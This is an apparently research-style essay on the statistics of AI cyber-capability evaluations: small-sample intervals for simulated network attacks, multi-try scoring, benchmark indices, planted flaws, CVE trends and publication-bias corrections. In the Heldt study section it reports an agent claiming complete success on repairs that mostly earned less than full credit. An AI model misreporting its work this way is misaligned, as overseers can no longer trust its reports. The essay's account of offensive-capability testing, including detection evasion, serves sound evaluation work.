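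Suppose a developer finds three incidents in 100,000 test runs, a rate of 0.003%. If only 1,000 of those runs had any connection to outside systems, the rate among them is 0.3%. If the model attacked something in only six of the connected runs, it succeeded in half of those six. The same three incidents could therefore seem reassuring or alarming, depending on which runs the developer counts.

If developers learn of incidents only when a victim complains, they will miss most failed attempts and overestimate the success rate. Searching the logs can also find failures, but only if developers look for attempts as well as successful entries. Readers also need to know how many runs the developer searched, even if it found nothing. If a developer finds no incidents in 1,000 comparable runs, it can rule out an incident rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. With only 50 runs, the rate could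 still be as high as 6%.

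## Controlled tests and the problem of small samples

In a controlled test, the tester fixes the targets, the budget and the number of runs in advance and reports every run, including the failures. This prevents the tester from showing only the successes. The result can still be too high if the targets are easier than real ones, or too low if the tester gets less out of the model than an attacker would. Most of these tests are also small, so chance alone can change the score substantially.

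### The UK test of Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a small target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The other kind is a simulated network. The Last Ones imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and a full attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

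The simulation is easier than a real attack because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is watching, and setting off alarms has no consequences. The risk of detection matters a lot in a long attack. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each of the 32 steps, only 0.95^32, or 19%, of otherwise successful attacks would finish, and a success rate of 30% would fall to about 6%. A model that knew about the defenders might behave more quietly, so we can't simply apply this correction to the published score.

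Other features of the test make the model look weaker than it is. The institute stopped each run at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. An attacker could pay for longer runs and might also build better software around the model. In a later comparison, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that the testers did not specially tune their setup to the open-weight models, and that this probably understated those models' abilities slightly.

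### What ten runs can show

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, its true success rate could be well above or below 30%. The exact 95% interval, the range of rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from 7% to 65%. The lower end is the rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

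The institute later received a newer version of Mythos Preview and also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the completed runs, from which the intervals follow:

| Model | Network | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
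| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

Comparisons between models are even less certain. Mythos Preview's first version completed The Last Ones three times in ten runs and Opus 4.6 never did in ten. If the two models were equally good, the three successes could have fallen on any of the 20 runs, and the chance that all three belonged to Mythos Preview would be

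10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 ≈ 0.105

It is equally likely that all three would have belonged to Opus 4.6. Adding the two probabilities gives a p-value of 0.21 (Fisher's exact test), so two equally good models would produce a split this uneven about one time in five.

These 20 runs can't settle whether the models are equally good, but other evidence favours Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 also failed all ten of its runs, and Mythos Preview's 3 of 10 against a combined 0 of 20 gives a p-value of 0.03. The average number of steps also favours Mythos Preview, and it uses more of the information in each run than pass or fail does. The newer version completed 6 of 10 runs against GPT-5.5's 3 of 10, which gives a p-value of 0.37, so the completed runs alone are poor evidence that it was better.

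More runs would help, and they needn't cost much. With 20 runs per model and the same success rates, Mythos Preview would have succeeded 6 times and Opus 4.6 not at all, giving a p-value of 0.02. The institute puts the cost of a full-length run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so ten more of these runs would have cost about $850.

Extra runs on the same network can't show how a model would do on a different one, though. Suppose a tester runs a model k times on each of m targets drawn at random from some larger population. The variance of the average score, which determines its margin of error, is

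B/m + W/(mk)

where B measures how much the model's true success rate differs between targets and W measures the variation between runs on the same target. Increasing k shrinks only the second term. All the intervals in the table describe one network each, and even a thousand runs on The Last Ones would say little about companies with different networks.

The same problem affects the 73% figure. The institute averaged five runs for each exercise, and a 70-task version of its collection contains only eight expert exercises. Eight exercises with five runs each would give the 73% a margin of error of about 14 percentage points if all 40 runs were independent. The margin would be about 31 points if the model always solved some exercises and never solved the others, because there would effectively be only eight observations. The full collection has 96 exercises, so the 73% may be based on more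 than eight expert ones.

### When nothing happens, or almost nothing

A model that fails every run may still be able to succeed. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It gives an upper limit of 3% after 100 failures and 30% after ten, though solving the equation exactly for ten gives 26%. So a model that fails The Last Ones ten times out of ten might still complete it a quarter of the time.

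The rule also applies to a model that never fails. The institute has six exercises that it expects to take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. If we treat them as a random sample of such exercises, the model could still fail on up to 39% of the others. The institute uses these exercises to estimate the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later beat that trend by a wide margin, but the institute could not tell how far ahead they were because it had so few long exercises and the models almost never failed them. It could calculate a length only because it limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task.

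Counts of exploited flaws raise similar problems. If attackers have exploited two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic, the rate is 0.45%, with an interval from about 0.05% to 1.6%. VulnCheck's larger count of AI-assisted discoveries, 14 exploited out of 1,061, has an interval from 0.7% to 2.2%. The intervals overlap too much to conclude that attackers exploit Anthropic's discoveries less often than those in the larger count. They also account only for chance, not for attacks that nobody has noticed or that will come later.

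### Counting any success in sixteen tries

Some tests count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in several tries. If each try has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one success in 16 is

1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 81%

A model that fails nine times out of ten can therefore appear to solve the task easily. This scoring also hides differences between good models, since a model that succeeds on 30% of tries would score 99.7%.

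Epoch AI's list of cyber benchmarks shows how much the scoring varies. OpenAI allows 16 tries on each of its 15 simulated networks and counts a network as solved if any try succeeds. For its capture-the-flag exercises, it makes 16 attempts and reports the estimated chance that at least one of 12 tries would succeed. Anthropic allows eight tries on SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 Ethereum blockchain programs that attackers had robbed. Most of the other listed benchmarks use the average success rate of a single try.

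Single-try scores and multiple-try scores usually cannot be converted into each other. Suppose a model solves 50% of a large set of tasks at least once in 16 tries. It may solve half the tasks on every try and never solve the rest, so its single-try score is also 50%. Or it may have a 4.2% chance of solving each task on any given try, so its single-try score is 4.2%.

Both kinds of score can be useful. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the software may need only one success in 16 tries, but an attacker inside a monitored network may lose access after the first failure, so the single-try rate is more relevant to them. Readers need to know the number of tries and the cost of each. Publishing the result of every try would let them calculate either score.

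### Epoch AI's index

One way to get more out of small tests is to combine them. Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend comes from an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks. The index adapts a method that Epoch AI also uses for general ability. The method gives every model an ability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s, and chooses the values that best fit

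expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Two models can then be compared even if they took partly different tests. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the index's progress since early 2025 and measured how many months ahead of that line each new model was. Mythos Preview's lead had a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap a little, but the best estimates differ by four months.

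The formula also shows how benchmarks hid the gap between the two models when scores were near the maximum. Suppose s is 1 and the models' abilities exceed a benchmark's difficulty by 3 and by 5. They would score 95% and 99%, a difference of fewer than two exercises on Cybench, which has 40. On a benchmark three units harder, the same models would score 50% and 88%. Mythos Preview had scored close to the maximum on Cybench and on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known flaws in old software.

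Harder benchmarks do show a gap. In ExploitBench, models try to exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, earning partial credit for progress towards full control. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1, according to figures Mosk cites from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body.

Comparisons that used the early version of Mythos Preview also did not show the gap. That version completed 3 of 10 runs on The Last Ones, the same number as GPT-5.5.

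Developers publish many of the scores in the index, and if they withhold their worst results, the index will put their models too far ahead. Epoch AI's interval doesn't obviously account for this, because the index doesn't include the withheld scores.

For Mythos Preview the bias is probably modest. Epoch AI attributes much of the model's lead to ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-Bench and the AI Security Institute's networks, of which only SCONE-Bench is Anthropic's own. The index also leaves out a result that favours the model. The institute announced that the newer version had completed Cooling Tower three times but didn't give its average number of steps, which the index needs. Recalculating the index without developers' reported scores for their own models would be a simple check.

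Epoch AI takes the results for OpenAI's simulated networks from OpenAI's reports on its own models. These results can be used to compare OpenAI's models with each other, but the comparison with Anthropic depends on benchmarks run on both companies' models.

### Harder tests for the newest models

By the end of 2026 the institute had built a harder network called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier networks, it had no weak route left by the testers for models to find. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

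The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 completed runs and its GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A small sample is enough to show a difference here. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, 12 of 12 against 0 of 3 would have a p-value of about 0.002. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably at least 78%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

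We can distinguish the two Astra models by time and cost, but not by success rate. Constantin gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its typical run took about three times as long and cost over three times as much. So even when a tester reports every run, the best result can become the headline.

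A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no passwords but in effect started as intruders who already had a foothold. The test therefore doesn't show whether they could have got in from outside, which the institute plans to test separately. The network had automatic defences but no security team or real users, and it was smaller than most companies' networks. The institute had also switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers shouldn't expect the same results.

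However, Thesis9 notes that the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

The lack of a security team matters because avoiding detection seems to be where the newest models have improved least. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on sets of individual skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these average success rates:

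| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This appears to conflict with the institute's view that Zero Energy supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the Astra models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that rating by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. The disagreement may be mostly about what "hardened" means. A network can follow good security practice, as Zero Energy largely did, and still be much easier to attack than one with a team watching it.

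Testing models on newer flaws is also useful. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws during training, or the newer ones may simply be harder. Testing an older model on both versions would help separate these explanations, as long as its training ended before anyone published the newer flaws.

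noze also gives a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym, which looks far from the maximum. But ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only about 60–70% of its flaws allow the kind of attack it asks for. If that also holds for the version OpenAI used, GPT-6 Astra exploited roughly two-thirds of the flaws it could have.

### Planted and unpublished flaws

In most tests of how well a system finds flaws, no one has a complete list of the flaws that exist. Curl's reviewers could judge the five that Mythos Preview reported, but they couldn't say how many it had missed. A tester who plants flaws in a program knows where they are and can count how many of them a system misses.

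For its AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA, the US defence research agency, planted flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs. The competing teams' automated systems had to find and repair them without human help. In the final in August 2025, the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs.

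The total for all seven systems is a weaker measure of any one of them, since it counts a flaw if any of the seven found it. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than accidental ones, particularly if they follow familiar patterns. The 18 real flaws show that even in this kind of test, a finding that isn't on the organisers' list may be correct. So planting flaws gives a reliable count of misses, but someone still has to check the apparent false alarms.

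Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tried to avoid testing models on problems whose answers the models had already seen. They built five test environments around flaws with no public description or fix. Four used flaws they had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched during the tests. The fifth used a protocol variant they had constructed. Models had to write an exploit or a repair, which was scored from 0 to 1 by fixed scoring programs, not other language models.

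On the attack tasks, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 averaged 0.59, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85% in Irregular's tests of finding and exploiting flaws. The two scores measure different things, and the models in the study ran in different agent software, which affects their results. Still, the large gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores is a reason not to rank models on one set of targets.

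The researchers also tested three older systems on 209 published flaws, where success rates for attacks ranged from 77% to 96%. Scores were lower on the unpublished flaws, but Heldt and colleagues explain that they can't separate the effect of having no public answers from the effects of using different models, tasks and scoring in the two parts of the study. A stronger test would give the same model the same flaws before and after their disclosure, with internet access in the second round.

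The 209 flaws are a real example of how related targets weaken a result. Opus 4.7 exploited 167 of them and repaired 120, a difference of 22.5 percentage points. Treating every flaw as independent gives a 95% interval of about 14 to 31 points. But the flaws came from only 46 code repositories, and flaws in the same project tend to resemble each other. When Heldt and colleagues allowed for this, the interval widened to 7 to 38 points, about as precise as they could have expected from 60 unrelated flaws.

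The study also shows why outside grading matters. The agent claimed complete success in 12 of the graded repair attempts on unpublished flaws, but nine of those 12 repairs earned less than full credit. The exact interval for that share is 43% to 95%, so false claims were common in these tasks even if the precise rate is uncertain. Passing one test wasn't enough either, because another exploit still worked in 92 of 524 checks made after a defending agent had stopped the original one.

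Heldt and colleagues chose software they knew well, so the five environments aren't a random sample of real targets. They also have to keep the code and exploits private while the flaws remain undisclosed. They have released anonymised results, which let others check the calculations, but anyone who wants to repeat the tests must ask for access.

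## What complete public records show

Researchers can also ignore announcements and count every CVE record, regardless of who found the flaw or with what tools. Anyone can download the full list, so no company can improve the result by publicising its best finds. The count also includes AI discoveries that nobody labelled as such. But software makers decide which flaws to publish, and researchers can't tell from a rising count alone what caused the rise.

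### The rise in 2026

Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, or 2.3 times as many. Monthly figures from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) show that most of the growth came late:

| Month in 2026 | All records | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4,275 | 2,035 |
| March | 5,923 | 2,926 |
| April | 5,649 | 2,561 |
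| June | 7,815 | 4,125 |
| August | 12,252 | 7,045 |
| October | 17,001 | 8,492 |
| November | 17,223 | 7,995 |

The total fell slightly in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and its steepest growth began in July. The usual 90-day embargo probably explains part of the delay. Other tools had also arrived by July. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April and started its own programme for trusted partners in May. The number of severe flaws fell in November, but almost 1,500 of that month's records had no rating yet.

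The share of flaws rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July–October 2026, continuing an older trend. When Lbath and colleagues held the mix of issuers fixed, the share was 38% in 2023, 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in the latest period.

Severe bugs at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. Most of the increase followed the rise in records of every kind. We would also expect an increase if AI were finding flaws that earlier audits had missed, but among flaws of known age, the share that were old rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Outside the Linux kernel, the age is known for only 2 to 3% of flaws.

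Records that software makers and projects issued for their own products rose 2.8-fold, while those from third parties rose 1.6-fold. Third-party records had been growing faster since 2022, and Lbath and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that the owners of code have gained most from AI. It could also mean that owners began publishing more of the flaws they fix. A similar change in reporting made Linux's count jump in 2024, when the project started issuing its own records and gave identifiers to thousands of bug fixes.

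### The spike at 21 organisations

To exclude low-quality submissions, Epoch AI counted only severe flaws published by 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Linux and Mozilla. In June 2026, these organisations published more than 3.5 times as many as in any month before the Mythos Preview announcement. The increase over a typical earlier month was much larger.

The multiple later shrank because people add and revise severity ratings after publication. In an update, Epoch AI (2026) raised the earlier record from about 440 severe flaws to about 490, so June's total of roughly 1,550 was 3.2 times the record. July's total was about 2,500, or five times the record.

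Empirical Security's mid-2026 analysis, *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*, was more sceptical. It examined the 100 issuers with the most records and found that only 24 had measurably sped up in the previous 18 months. It criticised analysts who select some issuers, add them together and declare a spike. Epoch AI selected its 21 issuers, but it used published criteria, such as making widely used software. The objection has also weakened, because by October about two-thirds of the largest issuers showed the increase.

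### Firms with and without the model

A spike after the launch could have many causes, so Mosk compared firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that could not get it. The first group was made up of the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, plus IBM, which joined in May. The second was 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from all its models since September 2025.

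The method is called difference-in-differences. It treats the change in the comparison group as an estimate of what would have happened to the first group anyway. Mosk's totals for the six months before and after the launch provide a simple example:

| | Disclosures per month before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Glasswing firm | 29.2 | 115.5 | 3.96 times |
| All Chinese firms together | 157.2 | 192.7 | 1.23 times |

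If the Glasswing firms would otherwise have grown 1.23 times as well, access multiplied their disclosures by 3.96 / 1.23, or about 3.2.

Mosk's main estimate is lower, at about 2.2 times as many disclosures. It comes from a regression on log(1 + N), where N is a firm's disclosures in a month, adjusted for each firm's usual level and for changes common to all firms. The estimated effect is 0.784, and e^0.784 is about 2.2. The 95% interval, calculated by a method suited to only 13 firms, runs from about 1.4 to 3.4 times. This regression gives CrowdStrike, which almost never publishes a flaw, the same weight as Google. In a second regression, which gives large firms more weight, the estimated effect is 3.1 times, close to the simple calculation.

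The extra disclosures were not mainly trivial. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times relative to the Chinese firms. Disclosures of memory errors, which automatic tools can easily confirm, rose no faster than those of flaws that require understanding how the software should behave.

### How well the comparison holds up

The estimate is correct only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the programme. Mosk checked whether they were already diverging and found no statistically significant difference three to six months before access. But the test was imprecise and could have missed a divergence as large as the effects estimated for the first two months of access, which were 0.24 and 0.52. The monthly estimates before access ranged from −0.48 to 0.03.

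Over a longer period, starting in January 2024, the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew almost 2% a month faster than the Chinese firms'. Allowing for that trend lowers the estimate only slightly, to a doubling. Mosk also ran a placebo test with a false launch date of April 2025 and found no effect. This makes a regular spring increase an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out another change in early 2026.

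One such event was Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February, which the Chinese firms could not use either. When Mosk allowed for a separate jump from that month, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell from 2.2 times to 1.6 times. That adjustment may also remove some of Mythos Preview's own effect, because some partners already had it in March. The adjustment hardly changed the estimate in the regression that gives large firms more weight.

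The second comparison group is 26 large firms outside China that were not launch partners. Compared with them, the increase was only about 40%, with weaker evidence. Mosk ended this comparison in May because some of the 26 may have gained access when the programme expanded in June. The early months of the Chinese comparison also show small effects, so the short period probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

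Oracle, one of the 26, made about 28 disclosures per month before the launch and 719 per month from June to September, more than any Glasswing firm. Anthropic didn't name the organisations that joined in June, so we can't tell whether Oracle had Mythos Preview or relied on other tools. The Linux Foundation, a launch partner, barely changed its rate of disclosure.

The appendix also shows that VulDB, an independent issuer of many records for Chinese products, issued 172 of them in April but only 18 in July. This drop in the Chinese figures would exaggerate the Glasswing firms' lead in the summer. But VulDB's average over the full six months was slightly higher than before the launch, so the drop should have little effect on the main estimate.

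A more serious problem is that outsiders also reported many more flaws in Glasswing firms' products. Reports from individuals with no stated employer rose from about 11 to 33 per firm per month, a much faster rise than at the Chinese firms. These people presumably did not have access to Mythos Preview. They may have used public AI models to search the best-known American products, or the firms may have become quicker at processing reports. Either way, access to Mythos Preview can't explain the whole gap between the two groups.

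The strongest evidence for an effect of access is the increase in flaws that firms found themselves, from about 4 to 32 per firm per month. But the records include only disclosed flaws, and a firm could have started publishing flaws that it used to fix quietly.

Mosk tested whether firms were releasing a backlog of old finds. The median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that waited more than 90 days did not change. This suggests the flaws were new discoveries, since old finds would normally have waited longer. However, a firm can reserve an identifier long after finding the flaw.

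### Where the outside researchers went

Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. Compared with a researcher who had never worked on Glasswing firms' code, one who had previously worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. Researchers were no more likely to stop reporting altogether.

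Mosk concludes that the exposed researchers moved to code where they didn't have to compete with a firm's own use of Mythos Preview. This is plausible, but their reports on Glasswing code had already been gradually declining during 2025. Researchers selected for a productive year often have a less productive one afterwards. The exposed researchers also faced many new competitors from outside the firms, so Mythos Preview may not have been the main reason they moved.

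The fall involves few flaws. For researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code, it amounts to about one fewer flaw in that code every two years.

### Could spending explain the spike?

The Glasswing partners received a new model together with a share of up to $100 million in credits, while the Chinese firms received neither. Mosk's comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the model and the credits. Anthropic also chose the partners, most of which were large software makers with security teams able to use the model quickly. A smaller firm might gain less from the same access.

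Epoch AI argued in June that extra spending could explain the rise in disclosures, because earlier models were already good at finding flaws. An invented example shows why the public figures can't settle this. The table gives the number of flaws found in the same code:

| | Old budget | New budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 25 |
| New model | 20 | 50 |

The public sees only that the count rises from 10 to 50. In this example, the larger budget multiplies the count by 2.5 and the better model doubles it. But the same rise could come entirely from the larger budget, if the old model would also have found 50 flaws with it. The public could distinguish these explanations if it also knew that the old model finds 25 flaws with the new budget and the new model finds 20 with the old budget.

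The credits were large enough to make Epoch AI's argument credible. By 22 May, Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. If the partners had used the full $100 million in credits, each flaw would have cost up to $10,000 on average. Mythos Preview's findings in OpenBSD had cost a few hundred dollars each, though that figure excludes the cost of checking them and includes findings of every severity. An older model could therefore have cost many times more per flaw and still found as many within the credits, provided that it could find those flaws at all.

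Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, relays Drew Breunig's observation that models did better in the UK institute's tests when the testers spent more on them. Breunig inferred that defenders would have to spend more on finding exploits than attackers do.

To settle the question, someone would need to run Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the same versions of the same programs, with the same supporting software, and count the distinct flaws that reviewers confirm. The test should use several budgets, because the model that is better at $1,000 per program may not be better at $100,000. Combined with these results, partners' monthly spending on each model would show how much of the actual spike came from the larger budget.

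Irregular has proposed measuring expected cost per success, according to Tom's Hardware. This figure can depend heavily on the cost of checking. Suppose each candidate finding costs $100 to produce and $400 to check. A confirmed flaw then costs $1,000 if half the findings are real, and about $556 if 90% are. A model could therefore make discovery much cheaper just by raising fewer false alarms, and Epoch AI thinks much of Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws comes from this.

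### Whether attackers used the extra flaws

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. Mosk estimates that access lowered this share by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall without a fall in attacks. If a firm discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14, the share is 1.4%. If it later discloses 3,000 and attackers again exploit 14, the share falls to about 0.5%, but customers face as many exploited flaws as before. Mosk found a similar pattern, with about 6.5 flaws a month exploited within three months of disclosure both before and after the launch.

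Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive. It was statistically significant after one month but not three when compared with the Chinese firms, and after three months but not one when compared with the 26 other firms. Exploitation of Chinese products also tends to become known late, a median of 175 days after publication, so a one-month window misses most of it.

The number of exploited flaws is uncertain too. Mosk's three-month estimate is compatible with anything from a 68% fall to a 38% rise, and the one-month estimate doesn't rule out a doubling.

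### Has the time to attack changed?

Lbath and colleagues found a median delay of 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 for flaws that CISA added to its known-exploited catalogue within 90 days of publication. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) also found that early exploitation had held steady, with about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026. In the same report, newly exploited flaws equalled 1.4% of new CVE records in that half-year, down from 1.9% a year earlier.

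Yet VulnCheck also reported that its median time from publication to known exploitation had fallen from 120 days in 2025 to 80. That median covers every flaw newly known to be exploited, including those published years earlier, so fewer reports about old flaws would lower it even if no attack came sooner. The 90-day limit in Lbath and colleagues' calculation means that faster attacks can raise their median. An attack that used to take 120 days but now takes 80 enters their sample as a slow case.

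Some security companies describe a much sharper acceleration. In March, Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report Shows Exploited High and Critical-Severity Vulnerabilities Surged* (2026) reported that attack timelines had "collapsed". Google's security firm Mandiant put the average time from patch to first known attack at 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 5 days in 2023 and −7 days in 2025. The last figure is negative because many attacks began before a patch existed. Most of the fall happened before language models were finding flaws in real software, and both companies' reports came out before Mythos Preview launched.

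The figures from Lbath and colleagues also don't show the effect of most of this year's flaws, because they include only records published by mid-July. That cutoff allowed time for attacks to appear, but more than half of the records from January to October were published after it.

### Two readings of the unchanged attack times

Defenders may have kept pace. Mosk found that Glasswing firms fixed flaws reported by outsiders as quickly as before, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But these figures exclude flaws not yet fixed. The latest data from the Zero Day Initiative are less reassuring. The median time from report to release was 148 days, longer than the initiative's 120-day deadline, though this is based on only 28 fixed flaws.

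A patch also protects only those who install it. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Defenders may therefore have kept pace in writing patches while many systems remained open to attack.

Alternatively, attackers may be using AI in ways the catalogues don't record. VulnCheck set up vulnerable machines to attract attacks and saw 61 of the newly exploited flaws used against them. CISA's catalogue contained only 12 of those 61. A catalogue also lists a flaw only once, however many organisations attackers use it to break into. If AI let criminals use the same flaw against 1,000 companies instead of 100, neither the number of exploited flaws nor the date of the first attack would change.

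Even before this year, attackers may also have had more usable flaws than they had time to exploit. Mosk found that the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds relative to the 26 other firms, while the number known to be exploited didn't clearly change. This is consistent with attackers having limited capacity and choosing the most profitable targets. AI could increase that capacity by doing more of the work of each attack, and the first sign might be more victims per flaw.

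## Which corrections for selective reporting carry over

Public records can't show what a particular model can do, so we still depend on what developers, testers and critics chose to publish for that. Medicine and psychology have a similar problem, because journals prefer studies that found an effect. Statisticians in those fields have developed ways to use the published studies to estimate what the full set would have shown.

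Most of these methods need many studies that estimate the same effect, each with a standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved the result. A drug trial with 30 patients has a much larger standard error than one with 1,000. If weak results are missing mainly from the small trials, the remaining small trials will show better results than the large ones, and the size of that difference is a clue to how much is missing.

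### Funnel plots and trim-and-fill

A funnel plot shows each study's estimate against its standard error. Precise studies should cluster near the true effect and imprecise ones scatter widely on both sides, so the points form a funnel. If researchers never published their small studies with weak results, one side of the funnel's wide end will have few points.

Trim-and-fill corrects the average for studies missing from the funnel plot. The analyst uses the plot's asymmetry to estimate how many studies are missing, removes that many of the most extreme results from the fuller side, recalculates the centre, and repeats until the estimated number stops changing. The analyst then restores the removed studies, adds an invented mirror image of each on the thin side, and averages the enlarged set. The method assumes that the missing studies are the least favourable ones and that only selection has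 made the funnel lopsided.

Vendor announcements don't supply the points for a funnel plot, which graphs each study's estimate against its standard error. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found is real, but it has no standard error because a single discovery isn't an estimate. The number of flaws found per program searched or per dollar spent would be an estimate, but announcements seldom give the number of programs or the cost.

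The confirmed shares of reports that Lbath and colleagues list don't all estimate the same effect. They range from about 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL. The two projects received different reports from different tools, so an average of their rates wouldn't describe either project.

Success rates from controlled tests raise a further difficulty. The standard error of a rate p from n runs is

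√(p(1 − p) / n)

With ten runs, the estimated standard error is 16 percentage points at a success rate of 50% and zero at 100%. A funnel plot of success rates can therefore be lopsided even if testers publish everything. Statisticians can transform the rates to reduce this effect, but trim-and-fill applied to the raw rates may add studies that never existed.

### Regression on the standard error

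PET-PEESE fits a line through the published estimates, giving more weight to precise studies:

x_i = b₀ + b₁ s_i

Here x_i is a study's estimate and s_i is its standard error. The corrected estimate is b₀, the line's prediction for a study with no sampling error. This version, called PET, tends to overcorrect when the effect is real. If PET's b₀ is significantly above zero, the analyst therefore switches to PEESE, which replaces s_i with s_i².

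Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, show that such a regression can test for selection if a study's precision is unrelated to the true effect it measures. They warn against treating b₀ as a corrected average, because selection makes the relationship between estimates and standard errors nonlinear and a straight line fits it poorly.

In hacking tests, precision and the true success rate are related, because testers can afford many runs of a short exercise but few of a long one. Suppose a model succeeds in 90 of 100 runs on a short exercise and in 3 of 10 on a simulated network, and the testers publish both results. The standard errors are 3 and 14.5 percentage points. A line through the two points gives a corrected success rate of

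0.90 + 0.03 × (0.90 − 0.30) / (0.145 − 0.03) ≈ 1.06

or 106%. The testers hid nothing in this example. The network was simply harder, and they ran it fewer times.

### p-curve

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. The p-curve method uses only published results with p-values below 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a result significant. If there is no effect, these values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, and 20% of them fall below 0.01. If the effect is real and each study has an 80% chance of detecting it, about 74% fall below 0.01. An analyst can estimate the size of the effect from the shape of this distribution.

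P-curve uses only significant results, so missing insignificant studies don't affect it. But it requires every significant result to have had the same chance of publication. A developer with thousands of real flaws to choose from will publish the most striking ones, which violates this condition. Launch posts also rarely contain p-values, because the developer isn't testing whether the model has any hacking ability.

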